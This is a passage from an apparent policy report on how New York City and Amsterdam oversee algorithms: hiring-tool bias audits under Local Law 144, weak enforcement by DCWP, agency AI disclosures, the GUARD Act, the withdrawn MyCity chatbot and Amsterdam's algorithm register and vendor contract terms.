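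The formula was also open to interpretation. An impact ratio should never exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did, usually because auditors disagreed about which groups could count as the top performer. Excluding a group from that role can raise the other groups' ratios. Suppose a very small group advances at 60%, the largest group at 50% and a third group at 42%. Measured against the small group, the third group's ratio is 0.70. If the auditor uses the largest group for comparison instead, the ratio rises to 0.84 and meets the four-fifths rule.

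Employers and auditors also often posted a new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the earlier results. This is probably permitted, because the law requires only a summary of the most recent audit, but nobody can check whether a tool has improved without a saved copy of the earlier audit. Gerchick and colleagues therefore began making permanent copies, but still had to drop one report that disappeared before they saved it.

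Researchers found 25 audit reports from 2023 but could find 2024 successors for only 13 of them. An employer was breaking the law if it kept using its tool for more than a year after its last audit, but not if it had stopped using it. The 12 reports with no successor found therefore identify employers worth questioning, but don't establish violations. Some of the 2024 reports also seemed to use data from the same period as the year before, so a new report did not always bring new evidence.

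Other omissions are closer to plain violations. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the required date of first use for 86% of the audits. The law also requires employers to post the audit in the employment section of their website, but some put it elsewhere. An enforcement officer could check both points from a desk, without any knowledge of statistics. But Gerchick and colleagues report that most of the problems they found were in audits that followed the rules.

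Companies nevertheless described the results in sweeping terms. One vendor said its audit ensured that "any biases" did not influence its screening features, although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on any point.

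### When applicants' race or sex is unknown

In 83% of the audits, the employer did not know the race or sex of some applicants, usually because they had declined to say. Audits must report the number of these applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues used it to calculate how far the true ratio could be from the published one.

If a tool selected 40 of a group's 100 applicants, and the highest group's selection rate is 50%, the published impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. If there are another 50 applicants of unknown race, the extremes occur when all 50 belong to this group and the tool selected either none or all of them.

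- Lowest possible rate = 40 ÷ (100 + 50) = 26.7%, which gives a ratio of 0.53
- Highest possible rate = (40 + 50) ÷ (100 + 50) = 60%, which gives a ratio of 1.2

So the published ratio of 0.8 is compatible with a severe disadvantage, equality or a clear advantage. At the upper extreme, this group would have the highest rate, so under the law's definition its ratio would be 1 and the other group's would be 0.83.

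Even a published ratio of 1 is limited evidence that a tool treats groups equally. If the tool had selected 50 of the 100 applicants, the ratio would be 1, but just 25 more applicants with unknown demographics would reduce the lowest possible ratio to 0.8. Several audits had far more applicants with unknown demographics than with known ones.

When Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios had a lower bound below 0.8. They acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that these applicants were distributed across groups like everyone else, the share fell to 28%. Both figures show how often the published numbers are too incomplete to rule out a ratio below 0.8, not how many tools actually have one. The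 share depends heavily on which applicants decline to state their race.

The city could easily narrow these ranges by also requiring audits to report how many applicants of unknown race the tool selected. An auditor with the tool's results could normally supply this number, and nobody would have to guess an applicant's race. Suppose the tool selected 22 of the 50 unknown applicants. In the worst case for the group, it includes all 28 who were rejected and none of the 22 who were selected. Its selection rate would then be 40 ÷ 128 and its ratio about 0.63. In the best case, it includes all 22 and none of the 28, which gives a rate of 62 ÷ 122 and a ratio of about 1.02. The range is still wide, but it is roughly 40% narrower than before.

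### What state auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt give the most detailed account of the review in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Because DCI sells audits under this law, it stands to gain if employers expect stricter enforcement.

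The state auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's general hotline, and posing as members of the public with AEDT complaints. Staff misdirected 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Most of the calls were not recorded as AEDT complaints, and the instructions for complaining online were unclear.

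The state auditors also reviewed the 32 companies that DCWP had examined and found at least 17 potential violations, where DCWP had found one problem. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the public posting of results. In reaching its conclusions, DCWP had not used the formal procedure for such reviews in its "Enforcement Workbook" or the help available from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation.

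The 17 are potential violations, which DCWP has not confirmed, and some companies may account for more than one, so it doesn't follow that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The gap between one and 17 is still strong evidence about the agency's review, because both sets of reviewers looked at the same companies.

The sample is much weaker evidence about employers in general. DCWP took the 32 names from Cornell University and ACLU publications listing companies that had posted audits. Its review therefore covered employers that had at least tried to comply and left out all those in a state of null compliance. The evidence on this law also overlaps. Gerchick and colleagues checked their list against those of other researchers, and the state auditors then reviewed companies that academics and campaigners had found. Their shared finding that many posted audits are poor therefore rests partly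 on the same documents.

DCWP could have investigated without waiting for complaints. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave it no power to do so, but the Comptroller's office concluded that it may investigate on its own initiative and rarely does. The Comptroller's reading is more convincing, because DCWP defended its reliance on complaints by citing its resources, not a lack of authority. WilmerHale also says the agency has investigative authority and its commissioner can issue subpoenas. The state auditors suggested places to start, including federal discrimination cases and complaints to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that name vendors or users of hiring software.

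### The agency's reply

Six months earlier, in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) had told the City Council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and that the administration in office when the law passed had given it no new resources to fill the gap. The agency had brought in the Office of Technology and Innovation to advise on the rules and had held roundtables with auditors, businesses and civil rights advocates. Mayuga said that DCWP had not received a significant number of complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

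The complaint about resources is fair, because the council gave a consumer and labour agency a statistical law on a subject it didn't know, and the agency had to write the definition of a bias audit. But a shortage of experts doesn't explain why DCWP made so little use of the experts in another city office, or why it didn't use its own workbook.

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread violation. That was true, but it is weak evidence of compliance because the agency relied on complaints from applicants, who seldom know enough to make one. Those who did call the hotline may have got no further than the test callers did. DCWP would therefore have received few complaints whether violations were rare or common. Wright and colleagues, who also couldn't show widespread violation, concluded more cautiously that the extent of violation is unknown.

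DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to clarify how to file a complaint, train staff to handle complaints, and track each one from intake to enforcement. It also agreed to consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools in its investigations. Demonstrations could be particularly useful because whether the law applies depends on how recruiters use a tool's score.

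Timko and Schmidt name three recommendations that it declined to carry out:

- research into why it receives so few complaints
- a process for finding potential violations without waiting for complaints
- a full investigation of the potential violations that the state auditors had identified

The last is presumably the one that DCWP counted as partly accepted, since it said it might review selected cases.

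These refusals undercut much of what the agency accepted. Better interviews and demonstrations can resolve null compliance only at employers that DCWP decides to investigate, and it declined to set up a process for finding them. Employers that post audits can expect DCWP to read their documents more closely and check each year whether they have renewed them. An employer unsure whether its tool is covered would still attract less attention by posting nothing.

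### 2026 under Samuel Levine

Samuel Levine became the agency's commissioner under Mayor Zohran Mamdani around the start of 2026, soon after the Comptroller's report. He had run consumer protection at the FTC during the Biden administration. According to WilmerHale, he has a reputation for aggressive enforcement and has made algorithmic decision-making an early priority.

Commissioner Levine has more money to work with than Mayuga did. He told the council in May that DCWP's budget for the 2027 fiscal year was about $78.5 million (Levine, 2026, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*). The agency had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, the most in its history. It is due to receive 181 new posts by the 2029 fiscal year, 77 of them in the first year. That weakens the old argument that the agency lacks resources, although the new posts are not earmarked for hiring audits. Levine said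 the first 77 would go towards implementing major new laws and protections.

DCWP also has a new research and analytics division. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* credits the division with helping to recover $131.5 million from DoorDash for delivery workers, and reports that its leader plans to use data analysis to strengthen enforcement of wage and hour laws. The division could also use its skills to look for missing audits, for example by identifying employers whose application pages run on a particular vendor's software and asking those without a posted audit how they use the software. There is no sign yet that it has begun such work.

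Levine's testimony lists many enforcement cases, but none under Local Law 144. DCWP obtained $5 million from three delivery apps over minimum pay, $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees over work schedules, and nearly $1 million in restitution from three employment agencies that had exploited people and violated their rights. The last of these cases show that DCWP can investigate employment agencies when it chooses to. The hiring audit law covers those agencies as well as employers, but Wright and colleagues had found no audits from any of them.

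No case or penalty under Local Law 144 appears to have been publicly announced by early December 2026, more than three years after enforcement began. The Comptroller's review did find a few enforcement actions before mid-2025, but described them as rare and poorly documented. It also found that DCWP had not checked whether the employers fixed the problems.

The rules also appear unchanged. In August 2026 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP)'s *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, its official page on the law, still directed readers to the 2021 statute and the rule enforced since July 2023, and mentioned no amendment. The definition that lets employers exempt themselves therefore still seems to be in force. DCWP has been writing rules on other subjects, including hidden fees and AI chatbots.

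More AI legislation is on the way, though perhaps not for hiring. On October 5, 2026, the council held what The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) calls its first citywide hearing on AI to bring together major technology companies, whistleblowers and worker advocates. The week before, Levine had given a speech on the administration's AI strategy, which emphasized enforcing existing laws. That could include Local Law 144, but the speech does not guarantee enforcement action.

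The hearing concerned ten bills. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) gives the objections of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The Chamber objects to broad definitions of "AI model", "AI provider", "chatbot" and "AI advertisement", which suggests that the bills are aimed mainly at AI developers and consumer products. It also objects to the enforcement methods, including private lawsuits and rewards for whistleblowers, neither of which Local Law 144 created. Either could help with null compliance, since a recruiter could report how much weight a score carries and an applicant's lawyer could demand the records in court.

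The New York City Council has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study and a published report on how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees. The 18 audits from 2023 would be much easier to interpret if the study also counted the employers that use such tools and those that have judged themselves exempt, but it could examine effects on employees without doing so.

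## New York's disclosure rules for its own agencies and police

New York City began trying to oversee its own algorithms before it regulated employers' hiring software. It set up a task force in 2018, told agencies in 2019 to report their tools, made the police publish surveillance policies under a 2020 law, and in November 2025 passed bills creating an office to assess AI tools before agencies use them. The public now knows much more about the tools the city uses, but no agency appears to have dropped one because of these rules. The best-known tool the city has withdrawn is a chatbot that told businesses they could break the law. The city withdrew it after journalists had tested it and a new mayor needed savings.

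### A task force without a list

Local Law 49 of 2018 created a task force to recommend how the city should oversee automated decision systems (software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them). Its subjects included how to explain a decision to the person affected, how to detect discrimination and what to tell the public. The task force took nearly a year to hold its first public meeting and 18 months to produce its report, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*.

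Its members never received a full list of the systems that agencies used. The law gave them no power to demand one, so they had to recommend rules for software they mostly could not examine. They also failed to agree on what counted as an automated decision system. A broad definition can include ordinary spreadsheets, while a narrow one can leave out a simple formula that decides who gets a benefit.

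Each problem made the other worse, because agencies can't compile a list until somebody defines what belongs on it, and it is hard to settle a definition without seeing real borderline systems.

In November 2019, Mayor Bill de Blasio followed one of the task force's suggestions and created the post of algorithms management and policy officer by executive order. The order also started annual reporting by agencies. Mayor Eric Adams cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to the new Office of Technology and Innovation. The reporting survived because the council had written it into Local Law 35 of 2022. A new mayor can revoke a predecessor's executive order without the council but needs its vote to repeal a local law.

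### What agencies report

Local Law 35 requires each agency to report every algorithmic tool it used at least once in the previous year. The NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), which covers 2025, breaks the legal definition into three tests. The tool must use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method. It must make or assist decisions about policies and how to carry them out. Those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, safety, benefits or other interests. Agencies don't have to report a tool that fails any of these tests, as some of the office's examples show.

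| Example | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score, built with machine learning, that decides who is eligible for a service | Yes | Meets all three tests |
| Web form that applies fixed eligibility criteria from state law | No | No machine learning or similar method |
| Statistical study of which clients do badly, shared with agency leaders | No | The agency doesn't use it to make decisions |
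| Model that predicts which agency vehicles will break down | No | No material effect on the public |
| Chatbot that answers residents' questions | Yes | Meets all three tests |

The omission of the web form is significant because a programming error in it could deny people a benefit, just as a bad risk score could. The vehicle example shows how much depends on an agency's judgement. If the vehicles were ambulances, the public would have a considerable interest in which ones broke down.

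For 2025, 19 agencies reported 86 tools, up from 55 in 2024, 46 in 2023 and 31 in 2022. Wider participation explains little of the latest increase, since the two agencies that joined for 2025 contributed only two of the 31 additional tools. The health department reported the most, with 17, and the police department reported three.

The other 39 agencies that took part reported no tools. They include the departments of buildings, finance and probation, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the hiring audit law. A report of no tools is as ambiguous as a missing hiring audit, because the agency may have decided its tools fell outside the definition.

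Council members have doubted some of the answers. At an October 2024 hearing, Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the technology committee, asked about tools that state auditors had found at the education department and that didn't match the department's reports. She also asked why police reporting on face recognition differed from what the public already knew, and what agencies meant when they answered "NA" (citymeetings.nyc, *Committee on Technology*, 2024). The technology office coordinates the reports but relies on the agencies for the information in them.

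Nobody seems to have checked some of the 2025 entries closely. The one for a school help-desk chatbot gives the launch date as August 2023 in one place and August 2022 in another. Another describes an algebra assistant as a large language model trained exclusively on one mathematics curriculum. That is very unlikely, since a model needs far more text to write fluent answers. The school system probably connected an existing model to the curriculum or trained it further on that material.

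The list also mixes trivial and serious uses. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) cites an environmental agency that used Google's Gemini to generate an icon for its noise app, and a youth agency that used AI to choose podcast clips for social media. The same list includes tools that rate teachers, match children to schools and interpret DNA evidence. It also includes a model that helps decide which families hear about 100 housing vouchers.

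### What the entries leave out

Each entry describes the tool, its purpose, its data and its vendor. In response to public sessions at four Queens libraries, the technology office added questions for 2025 about how often an agency uses the tool and how autonomous it is. But the form has no field for the tool's accuracy, any bias testing, complaints about it or its cost.

The entry for a child welfare model illustrates what the city's disclosures leave out. The Administration for Children's Services, which investigates suspected abuse, can give an extra quality review to about 3,000 of its roughly 50,000 investigations a year. Since 2018 a model has helped choose them by predicting which children are most likely to suffer severe harm, defined as substantiated physical or sexual abuse within the next 24 months. The entry does disclose that investigators never see the scores and that the model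 doesn't decide what services a family gets.

It also reports that the agency trained the model on 815,284 past observations and tested it on another 205,241. It does not report how well the model performed, such as what share of the children who later suffered severe harm were in the cases it selected. Choosing 3,000 of 50,000 investigations at random would include about 6% of those children. A model that included 30% would make the reviews five times better targeted than random selection, while one that included 7% would hardly be worth running. The agency presumably has this figure from its own test and could publish it with little effort.

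The entry is also vague about the model's inputs, referring only to administrative data about a family's past and present involvement with child welfare. Route Fifty reports that the agency has come under scrutiny for a risk tool, apparently this one, that uses variables correlated with social class, such as neighbourhood and family size. The agency retrained the model in 2025 and may have changed the variables, but the entry doesn't list them.

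Entries for vendors' products tend to contain even less information. The entry for ShotSpotter, a system of microphones that alerts police to possible gunfire, describes the training data as proprietary and gives no false alarm rate or frequency of use. Yet the police department acknowledges in the same entry that alerts may lead it to send more resources to "problematic locations", so false alarms could affect how heavily it polices a neighbourhood.

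The new autonomy field doesn't help much with this because it records how much people are involved, not how much harm a mistake could do. It classes ShotSpotter as "informative" because people act on its output, and Google Translate as "fully autonomous" because it runs by itself.

The reports also arrive late. A tool first used in January 2025 would appear in the March 2026 report, almost 15 months later. Local Law 35 can help New Yorkers know what to ask about, but gives them no chance to object before an agency starts using a tool.

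### The state's audit

In 2023 the State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of how the city governed AI between January 2019 and November 2022. The sample included the police and the departments of education, buildings and children's services. City & State's *State comptroller* (2023) reports that DiNapoli concluded the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework". Agencies had to report some of their AI each year, but the audit found that "there were no rules or guidance on the actual use of AI", according to Smart Cities Dive, so an agency could meet all of its obligations by accurately describing a poor tool.

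The Adams administration responded in October 2023 with an AI Action Plan containing 37 actions. A year later, the technology office told the council that it had started or completed 31. By November 2025 it had "addressed" 35, but Route Fifty could not determine which ones it had finished. The plan's principles were voluntary. When Gutiérrez asked at the 2024 hearing what happened to agencies that ignored them, Alex Foard, the technology office's executive director of research and collaboration, could not name a specific means of enforcement.

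In an August 2026 follow-up, DiNapoli's office found that the city had only partly carried out each of the office's three 2023 recommendations. The city had developed definitions of AI, published preliminary guidance on generative AI, convened a steering committee and begun work on a process for assessing risk. But as of April it still lacked requirements for approving tools, procedures to ensure data quality, and monitoring for accuracy and bias.

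Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports the auditors' recurring concern that much of this depended on agencies' voluntary cooperation. Agencies went through risk assessments on a "consultative or voluntary basis" and reported their own tools, and the city had no complete inventory. A spokesperson for the technology office replied, correctly, that the latest Local Law 35 report documented a record number of tools, but the report could still omit many others.

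### The MyCity chatbot

The city launched its MyCity chatbot in autumn 2023 to answer business owners' questions about rules, permits and licences. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and was part of the larger MyCity project to put city services in one place. Adams presented the chatbot as an example of how AI could help government deliver more for New Yorkers.

In early 2024, reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, two non-profit newsrooms, tested the chatbot and found that it gave illegal advice with confidence. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recalls some of the answers:

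- Employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.
- Landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal housing subsidy.
- Shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. These were basic questions for a service aimed at businesses, and anyone with a list of common legal duties could have tested the chatbot on them before launch.

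The city kept the chatbot online. Fortune (2024) reported that Adams admitted it was "wrong in some areas" but promised to fix the problems. Officials improved some answers, appeared to limit the questions it would take, and strengthened the warnings. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) quotes the new instruction to "always double-check its information" and not to treat the answers as legal or professional advice. The instruction was sensible, but it left business owners to do the work that the chatbot was supposed to save them.

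In March 2025 the city expanded the chatbot's scope from business to government services in general. Nine months later, the city comptroller, an elected official separate from the state comptroller, found that the chatbot was still in beta testing and did not consistently give accurate answers. New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s* (2025) also concluded that the city had spent more than $100 million on the whole MyCity project and managed it poorly. The technology office disagreed with all seven of the audit's recommendations.

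The city had taken the chatbot down by February 4, 2026, almost two years after the first reports of its illegal advice. In January, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, had called it "functionally unusable" and named it as a possible saving while discussing a $12 billion budget gap. He put its cost at around half a million dollars, and the city had reportedly spent nearly $600,000 on building its foundations. A spokesperson said that a member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and told the mayor about it.

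Local Law 35 contributed little to this outcome. The chatbot's entry in the city's disclosure for 2025 describes its purpose, vendors and new content, and notes that the city decommissioned it in February 2026. The entry doesn't mention the wrong answers or the reason for the closure.

The case shows that outsiders can test a public chatbot without the city's help by asking it questions and checking the answers against the law. They can't test the child welfare model this way because they have neither the families' records nor the scores. A similar failure there could therefore last much longer. For tools like that, the public depends on what the agency discloses or on an inspector with access to the records.

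### Surveillance policies without a vote

The Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020 requires the police department to publish a use policy for its surveillance technologies, covering what each can do, the rules for using it and who may see the data. The public can comment on a draft before the department issues the final version. The act does not let the council reject a policy or block a purchase, whereas San Francisco requires its elected supervisors to approve surveillance tools.

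The department published 36 draft policies in early 2021. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *S.T.O.P., Hogan Lovells Release “New CCOPS On The Beat” Report* (2021) describes them as full of boilerplate, typos and errors. The New York privacy group compared surveillance laws in at least 15 places and judged New York's the weakest. It campaigns against police surveillance and wanted a stronger law, so it was not neutral. But the city's Department of Investigation, which must audit compliance with the act, supported its complaint about boilerplate.

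The Department of Investigation's reviews found that the police had relied on generic language and grouped different technologies under a single policy. Grouping makes a policy harder to use because readers can't tell which rules apply to which device. It can also let new technology avoid scrutiny. If the police treat a camera on a robot as just another camera, they can add it to an existing policy without a new draft and a new round of public comment.

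The police department maintained that it had complied with the act and resisted most of the recommended changes. Its position had some basis, because the original wording left room for argument about how detailed a policy must be and when a new device needs its own. The council responded in 2025 by amending the act to require more specific policies for individual technologies and fuller disclosure of who outside the department receives the data, but it did not give itself a vote on the technologies.

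The POST Act and Local Law 35 overlap, but comparing the disclosures made under them doesn't show how many AI tools the police use. The department published 36 surveillance policies under the POST Act in 2021 and reported three algorithmic tools under Local Law 35 for 2025. Much of the difference may be legitimate, because a simple camera or tracking device can be surveillance technology without using machine learning. Conversely, some algorithmic tools don't gather surveillance data. Patternizr, which the police reported under Local Law 35, compares crime reports they already hold to find burglaries, robberies and thefts that the same person may have committed.

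Patternizr's entry says that the police trained the software on crime patterns that analysts had identified between 2006 and 2015, and that its only update in 2025 was routine maintenance. This gives a defence lawyer or council member grounds to ask whether patterns from that period still resemble current crime. But neither law requires the department to show how often the software's suggestions are right.

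### The GUARD Act

On November 25, 2025, the council passed three bills known together as the GUARD Act, for "Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure". The bills, which have since become law, go further than the earlier rules by providing for someone outside the agency to examine a tool before the agency uses it.

Introduction 199-A, which passed 48–0, creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. According to the summary in intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), the office must analyse the tools agencies use and assess their risks before deployment. It must also set up an online platform for questions and comments about specific tools and a way for the public to complain, and take "corrective action". It sends a summary of its assessments to the mayor and the council.

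Introduction 926-A requires the office to set minimum standards for agencies that develop, buy or use "public-impacting" AI. The New York City Council expects the standards to cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation. Introduction 1024-A requires the office to publish a list of every AI system it has assessed before deployment.

That list includes an agency's tool only after the office has assessed it, so it is not a full register. An office that assessed nothing could publish an empty list and still comply with Introduction 1024-A. The annual reports under Local Law 35 are therefore still needed. Comparing them with the list would show which tools agencies had used without the office assessing them first.

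Much also depends on what "corrective action" means in practice. If the office can order an agency to suspend a tool, the city will be able to impose consequences, which it could not do under its earlier rules. If the office can only recommend changes, agencies may treat its recommendations much as they treated the voluntary principles. John Paul Farmer, who was chief technology officer under de Blasio, asked after the vote whether City Hall would empower the office and include it in decisions about approving tools. He also wanted reviews to be quick and agencies to have room to experiment with low-risk uses.

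The technology office had opposed earlier drafts. At the October 2024 hearing, Foard warned that creating a separate office, then called the Office of Algorithmic Data Integrity, could have unintended consequences. The technology office was more sympathetic to a central list of tools. Foard described the technology office's role as advising and enabling agencies, and said it was too early to know whether a future monitoring process would involve enforcement or recommendations to stop using a tool. Foard supported transparency "wherever we can" but could not say which parts of agencies' risk assessments would become public, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Responsibility for AI risk assessment and potential public disclosure* (2024).

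Gutiérrez found this unpersuasive, and the action plan's record supports that view. The technology office already had broad authority over city technology under a 2022 executive order but had not used it to set binding rules for AI. The office's worry about duplication or delay might have justified a different design, but not leaving the principles unenforced.

Civil liberties groups thought the drafts required too little. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project supported the bills' foundation but objected that they did not specify standards for using AI or set criteria for audits. The New York Civil Liberties Union also raised concerns at the 2024 hearing.

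Maestro's objection still seems important. The final package, as the New York City Council describes it, leaves the new office to set the standards. This makes them easier to update as the technology changes, but the office could also use that power to narrow the requirements, as an agency's rules did considerably with the hiring audit law. The term "public-impacting" could cause a similar problem if agencies decide for themselves which systems it covers.

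### The new office in 2026

The city was supposed to create the Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026, but missed the deadline. Over the summer, City Hall said the work was moving ahead and the budget included six positions. By early September it had announced nothing further about the office's plans or work. The positions may still be unfilled, and no assessment by the office appears to be public.

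Six people could probably review the city's new tools if they set priorities. The number of reported tools grew by 31 in 2025. If the office had to assess that many new tools each year, each employee would handle about five. One person could easily assess five captioning programs, but would struggle with five models that score children or criminal suspects while also helping to write standards, answering complaints and looking into the 86 tools already reported. The office will also have more work if it gets agencies to report tools they now leave out.

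The administration has appointed people who could make the office effective. Lisa Gelobter, a computer scientist, became chief technology officer early in 2026. City & State's *City Hall hires expert on AI and privacy* (2026) reports that Rashida Richardson, a civil rights lawyer who studies AI and had worked at the White House and the Federal Trade Commission, joined as a senior adviser on technology. But as of early September, the technology office under Mamdani had issued no new guidance of its own on how agencies should use AI, and existing uses appeared largely to continue.

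## Amsterdam: a public register, contract terms and a welfare model tested before use

In November 2023 Amsterdam dropped a model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, after a live trial found it biased and no better than caseworkers at spotting problems. The city had already opened one of the first public algorithm registers and written contract terms that require vendors to explain their software. Neither had much influence on the decision to drop the model. The model's register entry still describes it as fairer than the existing process, and the contract terms never applied because the city built the model itself.

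### The register

Amsterdam and Helsinki launched their algorithm registers in 2020. Amsterdam's first entries covered who was accountable for each algorithm, what data it used and where a civil servant intervened, according to Silicon Canals. Some entries also linked to the code.

Amsterdam added its welfare model, Smart Check, to the city's Algorithm Register in spring 2023, around the time the model's live trial began. The entry is titled *Researchworthiness*, a machine translation of the Dutch for "worth investigating". New York agencies report a tool only after the year in which they used it, so residents there would have waited longer for this information.

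| Field | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| Category | "Impactful" algorithm |
| Impact assessments | Data protection (with a link), human rights, and an ethics guide |
| Status | Out of use |
| Dates | No start date; ended September 2023 |
| Contact | A general city email address |
| Goal | Find applications that need investigating and spare other applicants |
| Considerations | More equal treatment of most groups, better judgement than staff, fewer needless investigations |
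| Human intervention | One employee checks the model's flag, another investigates, a third decides |
| Risk management | Names of the assessments, and a promise to monitor the trial closely |
| Data | Citizen number, address, housing, earlier benefits, assets, income |
| Technical design | The "considerations" again, almost word for word |

An applicant could learn from the register entry what kinds of data the city used and that a person made the final decision. But the entry does not identify the type of model, list its 15 variables individually, give the score that triggered an investigation or include any results from the trial. A reader today would conclude that Amsterdam had given up a fairer and more accurate method without saying why.

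The entry was last changed on September 10, 2025, almost two years after the city stopped the project. At least two other entries on the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* list changed within twenty minutes of it, so this was probably a bulk update rather than a review. The impact assessment field is empty in both of those entries, which are for a smart noise meter and a dashboard of business closures.

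The Dutch government opened a national algorithm register in early 2022, partly in response to a parliamentary motion. Amsterdam's register merged into it on January 1, 2025, which reduced the city's management costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). On June 5, 2026, the national register held 1,450 descriptions, 69 of them from Amsterdam, and 513 organisations had joined. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) classes 41 of the descriptions as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful" and the rest as "other".

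These counts are a poor guide to how much each city uses algorithms. Asten, a small municipality near Eindhoven, lists 13, while Eindhoven lists six. Dozens of municipalities, including Maastricht and Zwolle, have joined without publishing anything.

No Dutch law requires government bodies to register their algorithms. A motion in the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament, criticized the register because it was not binding and many algorithms were missing. When the Dutch government (2025) considered a legal duty to register, officials advised that it would slow things down, take a lot of time and money, and require an expensive system of supervision. That September, the state secretary told parliament in the Dutch Ministry of the Interior's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025) that the time was not yet right for such a duty.

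The cost of supervision is a weak reason to prefer a voluntary register, because someone has to check the entries in a voluntary register too. The ministry has asked the government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the entries.

National bodies have instead promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025 and their tools for selecting people for checks by the end of 2026. These promises don't cover cities. The Dutch government's *Brief moties, toezeggingen en rapporten digitalisering* (2026) also allows agencies to withhold details that fraudsters could exploit, such as selection criteria. The concern about fraud is reasonable, but withholding these details could remove the most useful information from the entries for tools like Smart Check.

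There is little evidence that many residents read the register. The ministry acknowledges that the register was meant mainly for citizens but increasingly serves governments, regulators and academics. Campaigners use it too. In *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten*, Bagchi (2025) used it to study, for the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, how the ten largest municipalities follow data protection law. Respondents to the Algorithm Register's user survey asked for fewer empty or badly completed fields, better search and publication of the code.

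The Algorithm Register's form is poorly suited to general-purpose AI. Amsterdam has an entry for ChatAmsterdam, a chatbot for its own staff, and the city hopes to find out, among other things, what employees use the results for. According to the entry, the safeguard is that an employee sees every answer before using it. But an employee could use the chatbot to tidy up an email or to summarise a welfare file, and the same entry covers both uses.

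### Contract terms

Amsterdam's contract clauses require vendors to disclose far more than the register does. The national version, *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen*, covers software that a municipality uses to investigate fraud, or to make or prepare decisions that considerably affect people or businesses. It also covers software for decisions about the municipality's own staff. The clauses distinguish three kinds of information.

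| Information | Who may see it | Protection for trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| How the vendor made the tool: purpose, choices, assumptions, kinds of data, risks, human role | The city, which may publish it | None |
| Why the tool reached a particular result: the main factors, and what different input would have changed it | The city, which may publish it, and people challenging a decision | None |
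| How the tool works technically: source code, training data, parameters, performance | The city and its auditors | Confidentiality, and destruction after the audit |

A vendor that does not want to give the city its source code can instead give it to an independent auditor that the city chooses, but the vendor must pay any extra cost. Confidentiality has exceptions, such as when the city needs the material in a legal dispute. The city may also publish an audit's conclusions even if they draw on confidential material, so it can tell the public that a tool failed without releasing the code.

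The vendor must also complete the city's register entry if asked. Unlike New York's hiring law, these requirements bind the company that has the information.

The city may audit the vendor once a calendar year, interview its staff and enter its premises. If the audit finds a breach, the city sets a reasonable deadline for fixing it, and a vendor that misses the deadline is automatically in default. Under Dutch law, the city can then normally claim damages or cancel the contract. But the city has to decide to hold an audit and pay the auditor, and a department that chose a product and depends on it has little reason to look for its faults.

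Municipalities have used the clauses in tenders. The documents for one tender included an early draft, the City of Amsterdam's *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de GIBIT voor het rechtvaardig gebruik*, and those for another included a related draft. A tender also included a version from the Municipality of 's-Hertogenbosch's *Modelbepalingen voor gemeenten voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2022). A more recent tender includes similar terms dated July 2025, *Contractbepalingen in aanvulling op de inkoopvoorwaarden voor verantwoord gebruik van Algoritmische toepassingen* (2025). The IT purchasing terms that Dutch municipalities share now also have an article on algorithms, which the town of Roosendaal adopted with the rest of the terms in its *Inkoopvoorwaarden GIBIT 2023* (2025).

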